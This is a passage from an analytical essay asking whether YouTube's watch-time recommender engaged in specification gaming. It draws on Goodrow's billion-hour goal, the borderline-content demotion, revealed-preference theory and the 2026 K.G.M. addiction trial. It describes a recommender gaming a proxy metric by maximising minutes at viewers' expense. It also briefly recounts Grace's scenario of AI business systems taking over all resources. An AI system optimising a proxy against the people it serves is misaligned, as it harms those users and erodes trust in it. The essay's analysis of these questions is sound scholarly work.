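Valued watchtime is a better proxy, but still a proxy. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) draws on a workshop with people from seven large platforms, several of whom found it hard to get any answer other than four or five on a five-point scale. If YouTube's viewers are as generous, valued watchtime leaves out very little. YouTube was also slow to settle on what to measure. In April 2019, seven years after the switch to watch time,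 the Los Angeles Times reported that the company had an internal measure called "quality watch time" and was still deciding how its new approach would work.

More recently, YouTube's Todd Beaupré said in Search Engine Journal's *How YouTube’s Recommendation System Works In 2025* that YouTube considers how viewers feel about the time they spend as well as what they do. In September 2026, PPC Land reported him saying that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value". His example was a viewer who sits through a video waiting for a payoff that never comes. YouTube now says its objective is long-term value to the viewer, which it judges by whether people return and feel the site was worthwhile. It weights each signal differently for different people and at different moments. Beaupré gave no data, so outsiders can't tell how far satisfaction overrides watch time when the two conflict.

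Advocates of the proxy case can fairly treat each of these changes as an admission that the previous metric didn't match what YouTube wanted. Otherwise, YouTube would have had no reason to replace clicks with watch time or to add surveys. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, found the same pattern across the industry. Companies notice a problem, build a way to detect it and adjust the ranking, usually after the problem has become widespread. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. Stray and colleagues suggest that moving from clicks to watch time may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

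But admitting that a measure is imperfect doesn't concede much. Skalse and colleagues' result implies that almost any measure a company could use is hackable, so YouTube would have found flaws in watch time even if the site had never radicalized anyone.

### The demotion of borderline content

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that come close to breaking its rules, which it calls borderline content, and fewer that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatant falsehoods about the September 11 attacks. The change would affect less than 1 percent of the videos on the site. Human evaluators rate a sample of videos, and software trained on their ratings finds similar ones and demotes them. Demoted videos stay on YouTube, where people can find them through search and subscribers may still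 see them recommended.

Hale (2019), in *Former Algorithm Engineer Guillaume Chaslot Calls YouTube’s Decision To Stop Recommending Conspiracy*, quotes Chaslot calling the decision a "historic victory" that would save thousands of people from rabbit holes.

By December the company had made more than 30 changes of this kind. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (2019) reports that in the United States these changes cut watch time on such videos from recommendations by an average of 70 percent, counting only recommendations of channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to. According to a footnote, the company compared four weeks in September and October with January, when it began to act. By March 2021 YouTube had extended the demotion to every market, and it aimed to keep recommended borderline videos below 0.5 percent of views.

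The 70 percent fall shows that much of the viewing of borderline videos depended on YouTube's ranking choices, and that the company could have reduced it earlier. It doesn't show that optimizing for watch time had made the recommender promote these videos, because demoting any other kind of video just as hard would also have greatly reduced its viewing. YouTube also decided what counted as borderline and published no absolute numbers, so the fall could represent a vast amount of viewing or very little.

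The demotion also differs from the earlier repairs in a way that counts against the proxy case. The surveys were meant to measure satisfaction better. But Goodrow wrote in 2021 that someone may report being very satisfied with flat-earth videos and that YouTube still doesn't want to recommend them, so even a perfect measure of satisfaction would not have solved the problem.

Caleb Cain, for example, kept coming back to YouTube and valued what he found there at the time, so he would probably have given many of the videos five stars. If YouTube wanted viewers who return and feel satisfied, it succeeded with Cain. The proxy failed in his case only if the company wanted something more, such as viewers who would still approve years later or recommendations that did no harm to other people.

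Some evidence suggests that YouTube did want more than watch time. It had kept racy and violent videos out of its recommendations since 2011, well before Tufekci's article, and in 2015 it began to demote sensational tabloid videos on the home page, so it was clearly willing to overrule its metrics. But it didn't demote conspiracy theories until 2019, after about a year of bad publicity, and the Los Angeles Times described its new metrics from that period as partly a way to ward off criticism and please advertisers. The demotion may have corrected a mismatch with what YouTube had wanted all along, or YouTube may have adopted a new aim under pressure. The earlier recommendations were specification gaming only in the first case.

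### Why clickbait is the clearer case

Stray and colleagues call clickbait one of the earliest recognised examples of a misaligned recommender, and it meets the conditions for specification gaming fairly well. YouTube wanted people to find videos worth watching, but a misleading thumbnail scored well on clicks because it hid what the video was like. Viewers who found out left within seconds, which YouTube could see in its own records. After it changed the objective, views fell by 20 percent and people watched more. That makes it reasonable to blame the old objective, even though nobody knows how much of the fall in views was clickbait.

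The Reply Girls exploited the system on purpose, which is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, so even this example isn't a pure case of specification gaming. But the recommender promoted their videos because its objective rewarded clicks, and it would have done the same for an uploader who chose a misleading thumbnail by accident.

Extreme content leaves no such sign in the data. Someone who watches a white nationalist video to the end leaves the same record as someone who finishes a good lecture. To show that the video was a failure, a critic needs evidence from outside the viewing log about what the viewer or the company really wanted. The critic also needs to show that extreme videos got more watch time than whatever the recommender would have offered instead. The corresponding claim about clickbait, that it got more clicks than the alternatives, is almost true by definition.

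The objective rewarded minutes watched, whether or not viewers believed what they saw. According to Cunningham and colleagues, ranking changes typically move broad measures such as wellbeing and polarization by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months, which is too little for most experiments to detect. They warn against concluding that platforms have no effect on these things, partly because experiments on individual users don't capture how ranking affects what people publish. Because such effects are hard to detect, the metric could have a large flaw without anyone having shown that it changed what viewers believe.

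### YouTube's counter-evidence

YouTube denies that borderline videos were good for watch time. In the 2021 post, Goodrow wrote that watch time rose by 0.5 percent over two and a half months when the company demoted "salacious or tabloid-type content", compared with leaving such videos alone. He also wrote that YouTube had seen no evidence that borderline content is more engaging on average. As an example, he said that people upload far more videos claiming the earth is flat than claiming it is round, but the flat-earth videos get far fewer views each.

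If other videos would have produced more watch time than the tabloid videos the recommender promoted, the case that watch time was a failed proxy is much weaker, because it depends on the bad recommendations producing high watch time. The recommender would have been a weak optimiser, and YouTube could have fixed the problem by making it better at maximising watch time, without changing its objective.

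An earlier description of what seems to be the same test complicates this. Cunningham and colleagues cite an account that Goodrow gave for a 2017 book by the investor John Doerr. Three weeks after the demotion, watch time was down by 0.5 percent. Within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group, whose recommendations YouTube had left unchanged for comparison. Facebook saw a similar pattern when it removed some of the quality measures from certain users' rankings. After a month those users were seeing about 0.4 percent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

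Tabloid videos apparently raised watch time for a few weeks and then reduced it, perhaps because people tired of them and visited less. Whether that counts as gaming depends on which measure of watch time was the literal objective. The ranking network of 2016 learned to predict the watch time that followed a single showing of a video. By that measure, tabloid videos could score well and still fail to give the company the loyal viewers it wanted, just as clickbait had. If the objective was total watch time over several months, recommending them was a mistake rather than gaming. The length of the trial also mattered, because an engineer who judged it after three weeks would have called it off. Goodrow said in 2020 that YouTube's experiments run from a week to several months.

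The test also concerned tabloid videos, which differ from borderline content and even more from extreme political content. People may get bored of a celebrity scandal after a month but stay interested in a conspiracy theory that explains the whole world.

Critics cite Facebook as evidence that borderline content draws more engagement. Cunningham and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who wrote in 2018 that people engage more with posts the closer those posts come to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like them. TNW asked Google whether the same was true of YouTube. Google declined to answer, though its spokesperson had told a conference that people engaged more with high-quality videos. Chaslot was inclined to believe Zuckerberg. But the comparison between the two sites is loose, because participants in the workshop found the link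 between low quality and high engagement especially strong for sharing, whereas YouTube's 2016 ranker was built around watch time. They also found the link stronger for political and health content, which fits Chaslot's account better.

### What an average can hide

YouTube's comparison of flat-earth and round-earth videos is weak evidence. The company had been demoting flat-earth videos for two years when Goodrow published it, which would lower their views however engaging they were. A large number of obscure uploads also lowers an average. And the comparison is about how much flat-earth videos appeal to people in general, while the recommender had to estimate whether one of them would hold a particular viewer for longer than the alternatives.

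The 0.5 percent result has the same weakness, even if tabloid videos are a fair stand-in for extreme ones. Suppose that a site has 1,000 viewers who each watch 100 minutes a week, and that it can demote a certain kind of video for everyone or only for the viewers who don't care for it. With invented numbers:

| Policy | Minutes each, 990 viewers | Minutes each, 10 viewers | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
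| No demotion | 100 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Demotion for everyone | 101 | 51 | 100,500 |
| Demotion for the 990 only | 101 | 100 | 100,990 |

Demoting the videos for everyone raises watch time by 0.5 percent, the increase YouTube reported. But the videos made up nearly half of what ten of the viewers watched. A recommender better at maximising watch time would stop showing the videos to the other 990 and keep showing them to the ten. The average suggests that the site's optimiser was weak, which was true for most viewers, but for the ten the metric rewarded the behaviour that critics describe.

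Nobody outside YouTube knows whether its viewers resemble the ones in the table. They might, since Goodrow himself wrote that borderline content satisfies a very small portion of viewers, and the claim about radicalization was never about the typical user. Cunningham and colleagues note that an average change of 1 percent across all users may be a 10 percent change for a tenth of them. They also cite a 2021 study of a change to YouTube's recommender that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5 percent of users most exposed to it, which suggests that the average misses part of the problem. Researchers at the ADL, an American anti-hate organisation, have complained that the public knows little about who watches potentially harmful videos on YouTube or how much they watch.

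YouTube could probably answer much of the question from its own records. Goodrow said in 2020 that the company tests almost every change in an experiment and measures hundreds of variables. It has published the effect of the 2019 demotion on watch time for borderline videos, but not on total watch time or on how much the heaviest viewers of those videos watched afterward. If those viewers spent much less time on the site over the following months, the old objective had been rewarding the recommender for showing them borderline videos. If they spent just as much time watching other videos, the objective had rewarded borderline videos little more than the alternatives.

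## The case that it gave viewers what they chose

The people who watched the most extreme videos may have liked them. If so, the recommender did its job of identifying what each person would choose and offering more of it. This position treats viewing as a revealed preference, one inferred from what a person chooses rather than says. Economists developed the idea for a narrower use than it gets in arguments about YouTube.

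### What economists meant by revealed preference

By the 1930s many economists distrusted explanations of behaviour that relied on pleasure, because nobody could measure it. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference through choice alone. The entry on *Preferences* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the central rule of this approach, the weak axiom of revealed preference. If someone picks X when Y is available, they should never pick Y over X when both are available again.

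Suppose that a viewer picks a history lecture over a rally speech, and a rally speech over a conspiracy video. If she also picks the lecture over the conspiracy video, her choices are consistent. An economist can give the three videos the numbers 3, 2 and 1, and she will always pick the highest number available. Those numbers are her utility function. If she picks the conspiracy video over the lecture, her choices go round in a circle and no such numbers exist. (The weak axiom doesn't rule out the circle if she only ever compares two videos at a time. A stronger axiom, which Hendrik Houthakker published in 1950, does.)

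So we can describe consistent choices as if the person were maximising a utility. The numbers only record an order, so 300, 2 and 1 would do just as well. They don't measure how much she enjoys the lecture or whether it does her any good. A smoker who always picks a cigarette over chewing gum is consistent, even though the cigarette is worse for his health. The economist Amartya Sen argued that people also choose out of habit, tradition and moral principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that preferences can't be closely tied to both choice and welfare.

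The theory also assumes that preferences stay the same. Someone who turns down an extreme video in 2014 and picks it over the same alternative in 2016 breaks the weak axiom. An economist can say that this person's preferences have changed, but the choices alone don't show why.

### An audience that was already there

In *Right-Wing YouTube* (2022), the political scientists Munger and Phillips use supply and demand to explain the growth of far-right video. They propose that the audience for white nationalist videos existed before the videos did. Newspapers and broadcasters had offered these people nothing that matched their views, and YouTube made it cheap for others to publish videos that did.

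One person can make an hour of political video in an hour, while an hour of television takes a team of camera operators, editors and producers. Creators can earn a share of advertising revenue, and fans can pay them directly through monthly donations or paid messages that the creator reads out on a live stream. The psychologist Jordan Peterson made more than $33,000 a month on the donation site Patreon before he deleted his page. Direct payments reward creators for having devoted fans, even if there aren't many of them.

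To explain the demand, Munger and Phillips point to people with grievances and time on their hands, especially young men without full employment or much company. Video also reaches people who dislike reading, or who can listen while they drive or work. In their account, the recommender mattered because it helped people find what they wanted, but it was only one of several reasons the far right did well on YouTube.

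Munger and Phillips studied 35 right-wing channels, which they sorted into three groups. From mildest to most extreme, these were the Conservatives, the Alt-Lite and the Alt-Right, which openly advocated white nationalism. Views of the Alt-Lite and Alt-Right rose from 2013, then fell steeply from the middle of 2017, even though these channels were uploading more videos. Views of the Conservatives kept growing or levelled off. Munger and Phillips suggest that many conservatives had watched the far right because it was the closest available match to their own views, and left when creators who suited them better arrived.

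The fall in far-right viewership is hard to reconcile with the theory that the recommender pulled people towards extremes. YouTube didn't start demoting borderline content until January 2019. By then the far right had been losing viewers for about a year and a half, even though the supply of its videos was growing and the recommender supposedly favoured them.

The evidence has weaknesses, though. Munger and Phillips knew how many views each video had but not when people had watched it. When they checked again in May 2020, old Conservative videos had gained so many views that the earlier trends were hard to see. They also accept that the recommender may have played a large part, and that YouTube may have changed it in ways that hurt the far right before 2019.

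Manoel Horta Ribeiro, a computer scientist who had studied how commenters moved between political channels, replied to an early draft. In *Comments on "A Supply and Demand Framework for YouTube Politics"* (2019), he suggested that bans might explain the fall. In his data, the Alt-Right channels that ranked first, third and fifth by views had all been banned, and some of their viewers may have followed them to other sites. He also argued that a hidden audience can't explain why people moved to more extreme channels over time. To him it looked as if the far right had found a place to draw in new people, not as if existing white supremacists had suddenly found their videos.

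His second objection is weaker than it looks. Someone who commented on mainstream conservative videos in 2014 and on Alt-Right videos in 2017 may have changed their views, or may have taken three years to find channels that matched the views they already held. A researcher would need to know the person's views in 2014 to tell which happened, and comments give only a rough idea of those views.

The philosopher Dan Williams offers some evidence of demand that doesn't come from viewing figures. *Is Social Media Destroying Democracy* (Public Seminar, 2025) cites research showing that the average European voter is far more conservative than the average member of parliament on issues such as immigration and crime. The gap is as large as the one between the average conservative member and the average socialist member. The essay also cites research suggesting that belief in conspiracy theories is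 no more common now than in the past. These findings make it plausible that a large audience wanted something the established media didn't provide. But wanting less immigration is very different from wanting white nationalism, and average belief in conspiracy theories can stay stable while some people come to believe more of them and others fewer.

### Who leads whom

If viewers' demand drives the market, one might expect changes in what people watch to come before changes in what creators make. Chandio and Nithyanand compared what channels produced with what people watched over time and found that changes in production mostly came first. For anger, however, influence ran both ways among people whose views had become more extreme.

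The result doesn't refute Munger and Phillips. If the demand was unmet, supply had to come first, because nobody can watch a video before somebody uploads it. The result counts more against the idea that the audience's tastes were fixed all along. In *The YouTube Apparatus* (2024), Munger himself describes creators and audiences "radicalizing each other". Creators see which videos get views, likes and comments, and adapt to them. If the audience changes as well, some of its later demand can't have been there at the start.

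A simpler version of the position is that people click on extreme political content, so a system that maximises clicks shows it to them. This version makes no claim about the size of the hidden audience. A commenter called reallyeli suggested it in the discussion of zdgroff's *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* (2021), an Effective Altruism Forum post that questioned whether recommenders gain much by changing what people want. The same argument would apply to a system trained to maximise watch time, provided that some people watch extreme videos for long enough.

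This hypothesis explains the recommendations without assuming that the recommender benefits from changing anyone's views. Reallyeli guessed that training would produce the same recommender even if extreme videos didn't change how predictable people are, because the videos get clicks immediately. But reallyeli also thought that watching them might make people more radical, and so lead to more clicks on similar videos. If so, a recommender that responds only to people's existing tastes could still change them.

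### Respect for viewers' choices

Defenders of the recommender can also object to the word "malfunction". When a viewer picks a video, watches it to the end and comes back for more, a critic who says the software went wrong seems to be judging the video by his own taste rather than the viewer's. Few people would call it a malfunction if the recommender led joggers to take up ultramarathons.

Williams thinks that educated liberals often come across popular ideas that their own media had kept out, and wrongly assume that the platform produced them. Munger adds that the rabbit-hole story flatters journalists and academics, because it implies that Google could solve the problem by changing its algorithm. That may explain why the story spread, but it doesn't show that the story is false.

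Philosophers face a similar difficulty when they define welfare by what people want. Some wants are misinformed or self-defeating, so many philosophers count only those that pass some test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that paternalism is hard to avoid if someone else decides which of a person's wants count.

Williams calls a vast amount of social media content terrible, worries that it endangers democracy, and accepts that algorithms make popular content worse. He claims only that people's taste for it is mostly their own. The argument from respect adds that outsiders shouldn't overrule that taste when judging whether the recommender served someone well.

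This is a good reply to a critic who objects to a video only because he dislikes its politics. It doesn't address objections based on the harm viewers may do to other people, or on the viewer's own later judgement. Caleb Cain, for example, later turned against the videos he had believed in, and respect for him doesn't determine which of his two judgements to accept.

### What faithful service requires

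A viewer's choice to press play shows that the recommender served them faithfully only if they had the preference before the recommendation, the set of options was fair, and the choice expresses what they want.

A person can have a preference before seeing anything that satisfies it. Someone who loves jazz may be sure to like a band she has never heard. So the test is whether the viewer would have chosen extreme videos if they had been available all along. Munger and Phillips's account of demand doesn't settle this, because loneliness and unemployment don't create a specific wish for white nationalism. Munger and Phillips note that online communities can replace missing friendships. Some viewers may have wanted company, which a football channel might have provided just as well. Cain may well have wanted the advice in Stefan Molyneux's self-help video, but that doesn't mean he wanted the politics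 that came with it.

The options matter because a choice shows only what a viewer prefers among them. Suppose that a viewer likes history lectures best, conspiracy videos second and celebrity gossip least, and that YouTube offers him only the last two. He picks the conspiracy video. The log correctly records that he prefers it to gossip, but a system that learns from the log may keep offering him conspiracy videos and never offer him a lecture. Munger gives viewers' demand a large role but still thinks that people are much more likely to choose a video simply because it appears on the home page. Apart from that placement, they have little to go on but the title, thumbnail, channel name and view count.

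A fair set of recommendations can't be neutral, since YouTube has millions of videos and must leave nearly all of them off the page. A more workable test is whether the viewer would still have picked the video if the page had included good alternatives with accurate titles. The answer also depends on what creators upload. Munger and Phillips searched for the most-viewed videos on "feminism" month by month. At the peak in 2016, the 35 right-wing channels in their sample had ten of the top hundred videos, and 219 mainstream news channels had five. Horta Ribeiro doubts that a search run years later reproduces what people saw at the time. If the figures are roughly right, though, even a recommender with no political leaning would have had a lopsided selection to choose from.

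YouTube's 2019 demotion of borderline videos is a partial test of whether viewers were choosing them, because people who strongly wanted them could still search for them. YouTube reported a 70 percent fall in viewing from recommendations, but that figure doesn't show how many people searched for the videos.

Even a choice from a good set of options may not express what the person wants. In his newsletter Slow Boring, Matthew Yglesias contrasts a teacher who recommended a long history of government because he thought Yglesias would find it interesting with TikTok, which ranks videos roughly by whether people will keep watching. When Yglesias says he wants to stop snacking and then eats crisps at a party, he regards the wish to stop as his real preference and the eating as self-deception. Someone else could say he really wants the crisps, and the record of what he ate can't settle the disagreement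 because it is the same either way. With autoplay, viewers may not have made a choice at all, because the next video can add minutes of viewing by starting on its own.

### Why a real choice can still involve gaming

Suppose that someone has liked conspiracy videos for years, and that YouTube offers her one alongside a documentary, both honestly labelled. With invented numbers:

| | Conspiracy video | Documentary |
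|---|---|---|
| Minutes she would watch | 60 | 40 |
| Minutes she would later be glad to have spent | 15 | 35 |

The recommender puts the conspiracy video first and she picks it. Nobody has manipulated her, and she had the taste before she arrived. But if the designers wanted to give her time she would value, the recommender has gained 20 minutes of viewing in place of 20 minutes she would have valued. That is specification gaming under the broad DeepMind definition, even though she chose the video.

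If the viewer were glad she had watched all 60 minutes, the designers could be disappointed only if they also cared about something other than her satisfaction, as YouTube later did with flat-earth videos.

Suppose the designers wanted only to match people with the videos they would choose. Recommending the conspiracy video is then a success, and no specification gaming has occurred. A critic can still call that aim irresponsible. Yglesias argues that nobody would accept "a lot of people read it" as a defence of an article that got something important wrong. But this objection is to the company's aim, whereas specification gaming requires a gap between the aim and the result.

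However, watch time isn't quite the same as choice. Ranking by watch time can put a long talk above a lurid video that people pick more often. A defender could reply that viewers also choose to keep watching. In any case, the mismatch favours long videos, and it favours extreme ones only if they hold people for longer. A more serious mismatch would arise if the designers meant to serve people's existing tastes but the recommender created new ones.

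Evidence of real demand therefore can't show by itself that the recommender did what its designers intended, because they may have wanted more than to meet that demand. YouTube's 2012 post to video makers suggests that they did, since it treated watch time as a sign of happier viewers.

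## The case that it did what the company wanted

YouTube wanted more than happier viewers. It sells advertising, so it also had a financial reason to keep people watching, and the recommender did that. On this view, the system was aligned with its owner, even if it also drew some people into extremism and so harmed them and the people around them. Similarly, a factory that pours waste into a river harms its neighbours even though its machines work as the owner intended.

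Someone who holds this view can agree with YouTube's critics about nearly everything, including that YouTube should have stopped recommending white nationalist videos, and deny only that the company wanted a different result.

### Aligned with whom

People often call a recommender misaligned because it serves a company at society's expense. In *The problem with social media is misaligned recommendation systems, not free speech*, Bullock and Korinek argue that social media companies have a public role of connecting and informing people as well as a private role of making a profit. The companies' recommenders are effective at maximising engagement, which may undermine the public role.

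Alignment is a relation between a system and somebody's aims, so a recommender can be aligned with the company that runs it and misaligned with everyone else. That misalignment matters even if it surprises nobody, but harm to society alone doesn't make it specification gaming.

Such cases don't fit well into the usual categories of AI disaster. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace, 2020), an essay for the research group AI Impacts, describes three. In misuse, the people involved wanted the bad outcome. In misalignment, the AI wanted it and its creators didn't. In an accident, nobody in power wanted it, but it happened through error. Grace thinks a likely route to disaster is an AI giving some people what they want at the expense of things they don't own or care about, which fits none of the three neatly.

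Her example is a man called Bob, who is deciding whether to get an AI system that plans business strategy and would make his struggling business thrive. He suspects that if this continues, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He probably gets one anyway, much as businesses use petrol vehicles despite climate change. Eventually the systems put all the resources in the universe into keeping twenty-first-century businesses going. This satisfies the AI's strange values, but it happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it. The legislators who left the decision to him may also have allowed it by accident.

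YouTube's executives resemble Bob in that they gained from the system while other people bore much of the risk. But Bob knew what he was choosing, whereas the executives who adopted watch time in 2012 probably didn't foresee that it might promote white nationalism. The recommender isn't much like Bob's AI either, since it predicted viewing minutes and made no plans for the world. Grace is right that an outcome can result from several parties' choices at once. We can still ask whether one of those parties got what it wanted, and there is a fair amount of evidence on that question for YouTube.

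### A billion hours a day

In *Stretch*, a chapter of the investor John Doerr's book *Measure What Matters*, Susan Wojcicki and Cristos Goodrow describe how YouTube came to pursue watch time. Wojcicki became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, and Goodrow ran search and recommendations.

In September 2011 Goodrow sent YouTube's leaders an email with the subject line "Watch time, and only watch time". Many people at Google objected, because Google Search aimed to send users to their destination as fast as possible. Goodrow answered with the example of someone who comes to YouTube to learn how to tie a bow tie. One video teaches it clearly in a minute. Another lasts ten minutes and is full of jokes, but may not teach the viewer to tie one. The Search people would have put the short video first, but Goodrow wanted the long one because "Our job was to keep people engaged and hanging out with us."

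This is good evidence for the view that the recommender did what the company wanted. Goodrow had thought of a case in which watch time conflicts with what the viewer came for, and he chose watch time. He said that viewers would be happier, but he thought this was true "by definition" of anyone who watched seven minutes of a ten-minute video instead of all of a one-minute video. If he meant that literally, watch time was what he meant by happiness, not a proxy for it, and no recommender could raise one without the other. Wojcicki doesn't seem to have equated the two. At the end of the same chapter she imagines two videos that someone watches for ten minutes each, and asks "which one makes you happier?"

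The change also cost YouTube money at first, because advertisements ran only before videos and people started fewer videos. But Goodrow expected longer viewing to bring in more advertising, which would attract more video makers and then more viewers. Companies often give up income now for growth later, so the early loss doesn't show that YouTube put viewers ahead of money.

In November 2012 YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day. They chose the end of 2016 as the deadline because 2015 seemed too soon and 2017 "sounded weird". To make the figure less daunting, they pointed out that it was under 20 percent of the time the world spent watching television. According to the chapter, nobody based the goal on an estimate of how much YouTube it would be good for people to watch.

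The goal then shaped nearly every decision. Goodrow told his boss he would resign if they missed the deadline. He writes that "we never did anything without measuring impact on watch time", and that if a change might slow them down, they estimated by how much and built a consensus before going ahead. In 2016 his engineers found around 150 improvements, some with gains as small as 0.2 percent. If all 150 had been that small, they would still have compounded to about 35 percent.

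At a billion hours a day, a 0.2 percent increase is two million hours. A million people could produce that by each watching two more hours a day, and YouTube had more than a billion users. A change that strongly affected one viewer in a thousand could therefore count as a success. Nobody at YouTube had to want those people to watch conspiracy theories, or even know that they did.

Wojcicki calls the goal "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else", and says she feared it could do harm if the company managed it badly. There were exceptions, such as the demotion of tabloid videos, which Goodrow's team kept even though watch time fell at first. According to Wojcicki, YouTube also began to factor viewers' satisfaction into its recommendations in 2015, while the campaign was still running. So the company wanted things besides viewing time, but anyone who proposed one had to justify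 it to colleagues who were all watching the viewing-time figure.

YouTube reached the goal in the autumn of 2016. In the company's announcement, *You know what's cool?*, Goodrow wrote that the milestone "represents the enjoyment" of the site's videos. He may well have believed it. If so, the company had two aims that it expected to go together and little reason to decide which mattered more.

### The search for a better number

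In April 2019 the Los Angeles Times carried a Bloomberg report on two new internal metrics at YouTube. "Quality watch time" was meant to separate good viewing from bad, but the company had not yet worked out how to measure it. The other metric counted all the time people spent on YouTube, including time spent reading and writing comments. YouTube was restricting its old goal and extending it at the same time, which suggests that it still hadn't decided how much growth to give up for better viewing.

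YouTube used its metrics to decide how to pay staff, and the new ones influenced search results, advertising and payments to video makers as well as recommendations. The report pointed out that an advertising business does best when as many people as possible spend as much time as possible on the site, so a vaguer metric could slow revenue growth. It also said the right metric could help marginalise videos that are popular in "small but active communities with extreme views".

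If YouTube was prepared to lose revenue to discourage such videos, it can't have wanted them by then. But the company was also trying to reassure advertisers, so it may have been giving up some revenue to protect the rest.

### The trial of 2026

A Los Angeles jury has since heard evidence about what YouTube wanted, in a trial about social media addiction and the plaintiff's mental health, not radicalization. She was 20, is known as Kaley or K.G.M., and had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Axios' *Meta and YouTube found negligent in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that she said addiction to social media had led to depression, anxiety and body dysmorphia.

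Goodrow testified in February 2026 that YouTube "is not designed to maximise time" but is "designed to give people the most value," according to The Star's *YouTube exec says goal was viewer value not addiction*. The plaintiff's lead lawyer confronted him with the billion-hour goal and company documents that described engagement as a priority, and told jurors that Goodrow's pay rose with the share price. Goodrow replied that YouTube didn't want anybody to be addicted to anything, and that it had added viewing timers and prompts to take breaks. The ABA Journal's *On witness stand, YouTube VP says his kids watch 5 to 6* reports that he said his children watched five to six hours a day on the platforms and that it was "very good" for them.

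Goodrow's denial is hard to reconcile with the years from 2012 to 2016, when he checked the watch-time graph every day, even on holiday. It is more plausible of the present system, which draws on satisfaction surveys. His remark about his children suggests he sincerely thinks long viewing is good for people. If so, he could say in court that the system maximises value, and in a book that the same system maximises watch time, without feeling he had contradicted himself.

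Some internal documents were blunter. Rachel Lanier, one of the plaintiff's lawyers, reproduces a selection of the trial exhibits in her *Written Testimony* to a US Senate subcommittee (Lanier, 2026). Slides from March 2013 put viewing at 175 million hours a day, which makes the billion-hour goal nearly a sixfold increase, not the tenfold one Goodrow describes. They also list autoplay among the features that would help reach that goal. In a February 2016 presentation, the team behind YouTube's main app wrote that it aspired to make an app that was "Addictive" and would "compel users to come back more and more often".

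The most quoted line, "Goal is not viewership, it's viewer addiction", comes from an employee's 2012 email. It is weaker evidence than it sounds because it appears in notes on a review of an iPhone app for video makers, and Newswav reports that John Harding, a YouTube vice president, testified that he was unsure whether it meant the company intended to make the app addictive. Another exhibit is a 2015 presentation by Tristan Harris, then Google's design ethicist, who compared unpredictable rewards in technology products to slot machines. Harris was warning his colleagues against this, so the slides show that some people at Google knew of the danger, but not that anyone in charge wanted addictive products.

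*YouTube* (2026), a digest by the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, covers other documents from a parallel set of federal lawsuits. In 2018 YouTube's digital wellbeing staff estimated that 32 million people aged 13 to 24, about a tenth of that age group on the site, habitually watched for more than two hours a day. In 2019 several teams wrote that driving more frequent daily use was "not well aligned" with efforts to improve wellbeing.

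One passage comes closer to radicalization. Staff responsible for young viewers wrote that one of the two biggest challenges for teenagers' wellbeing was recommendations of low-quality content that can "normalize unhealthy beliefs or behaviors". The digest presents this as an admission of guilt, but the staff listed it as a problem they still had to solve, which counts against the idea that YouTube got what it wanted. And since the document is about teenagers' wellbeing, "unhealthy beliefs" may refer to dieting or body image rather than politics.

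Lanier and the Tech Oversight Project both chose documents that would make YouTube look bad. A fair sample of the company's internal writing from these years would presumably contain more about satisfied viewers. It would probably also contain plenty about growth, since Goodrow and Wojcicki talked about that voluntarily.

### The verdict and the appeal

On 25 March 2026 the jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and YouTube negligent. The damages came to $6 million, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). Half was compensation, of which YouTube had to pay 30 percent, or $900,000. The other half was punitive, with $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube. The jurors split 10 to 2 on negligence and 9 to 3 on damages, according to the Daily Journal.

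Negligence doesn't require anyone to have wanted the harm. The Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) asked jurors whether YouTube knew, or should "reasonably have known", that its design was likely to be dangerous to minors, so they could answer yes even if the company had never considered the danger.

To award punitive damages, the jurors also had to find by clear and convincing evidence that YouTube had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud", and they did so on a separate *Verdict Form* for damages. In California, malice can mean either a wish to injure people or a conscious disregard for their safety, so the finding does not by itself show that YouTube intended harm.

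Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict on 9 June. The Social Media Victims Law Center's *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), a press release from the plaintiff's side, quotes her as finding substantial evidence that YouTube "prioritized its own profits over the safety concerns of its minor users". Her finding is very close to the view that the company got what it wanted at other people's expense, though it concerns compulsive viewing by children rather than radicalization.

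Later that month YouTube settled the next test case, a month before the trial was due to start. Patton (2026) reports in *YouTube Settles Bellwether Social Media Harm Suit Ahead of California Trial* that the terms are confidential. On 13 July YouTube filed notice of appeal in Kaley's case. ABC News (2026) reports in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* that YouTube's lawyers would set out their arguments in later filings.

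The verdict can't settle whether YouTube radicalized viewers, because that charge is entirely about which videos YouTube recommended, and the jury could not hold a company liable for those recommendations. Section 230, a US statute, generally shields websites from liability for what their users post. *Why the Feel-Good K.G.M. Social Media Verdict is Troubling* (Calvert, 2026) explains that the judge therefore told jurors they could not hold a company liable for "recommending any third-party content" to the plaintiff. They could consider only design features such as autoplay. Kuhl wrote in her June ruling, quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, that these features maximised engagement "regardless of the particular content".

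The documents are still relevant in one respect, because they show how badly YouTube wanted people to watch. Calvert also quotes the legal scholar Erwin Chemerinsky, who objects that all media try to keep their audience, and that novels and television series use cliffhangers to do it. This is a good reason not to treat a wish for long viewing as a wish to harm. But it doesn't support the claim that watch time was only a proxy for a nobler goal, since a television network that uses cliffhangers usually does want people to keep watching.

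### Extreme videos were bad for business

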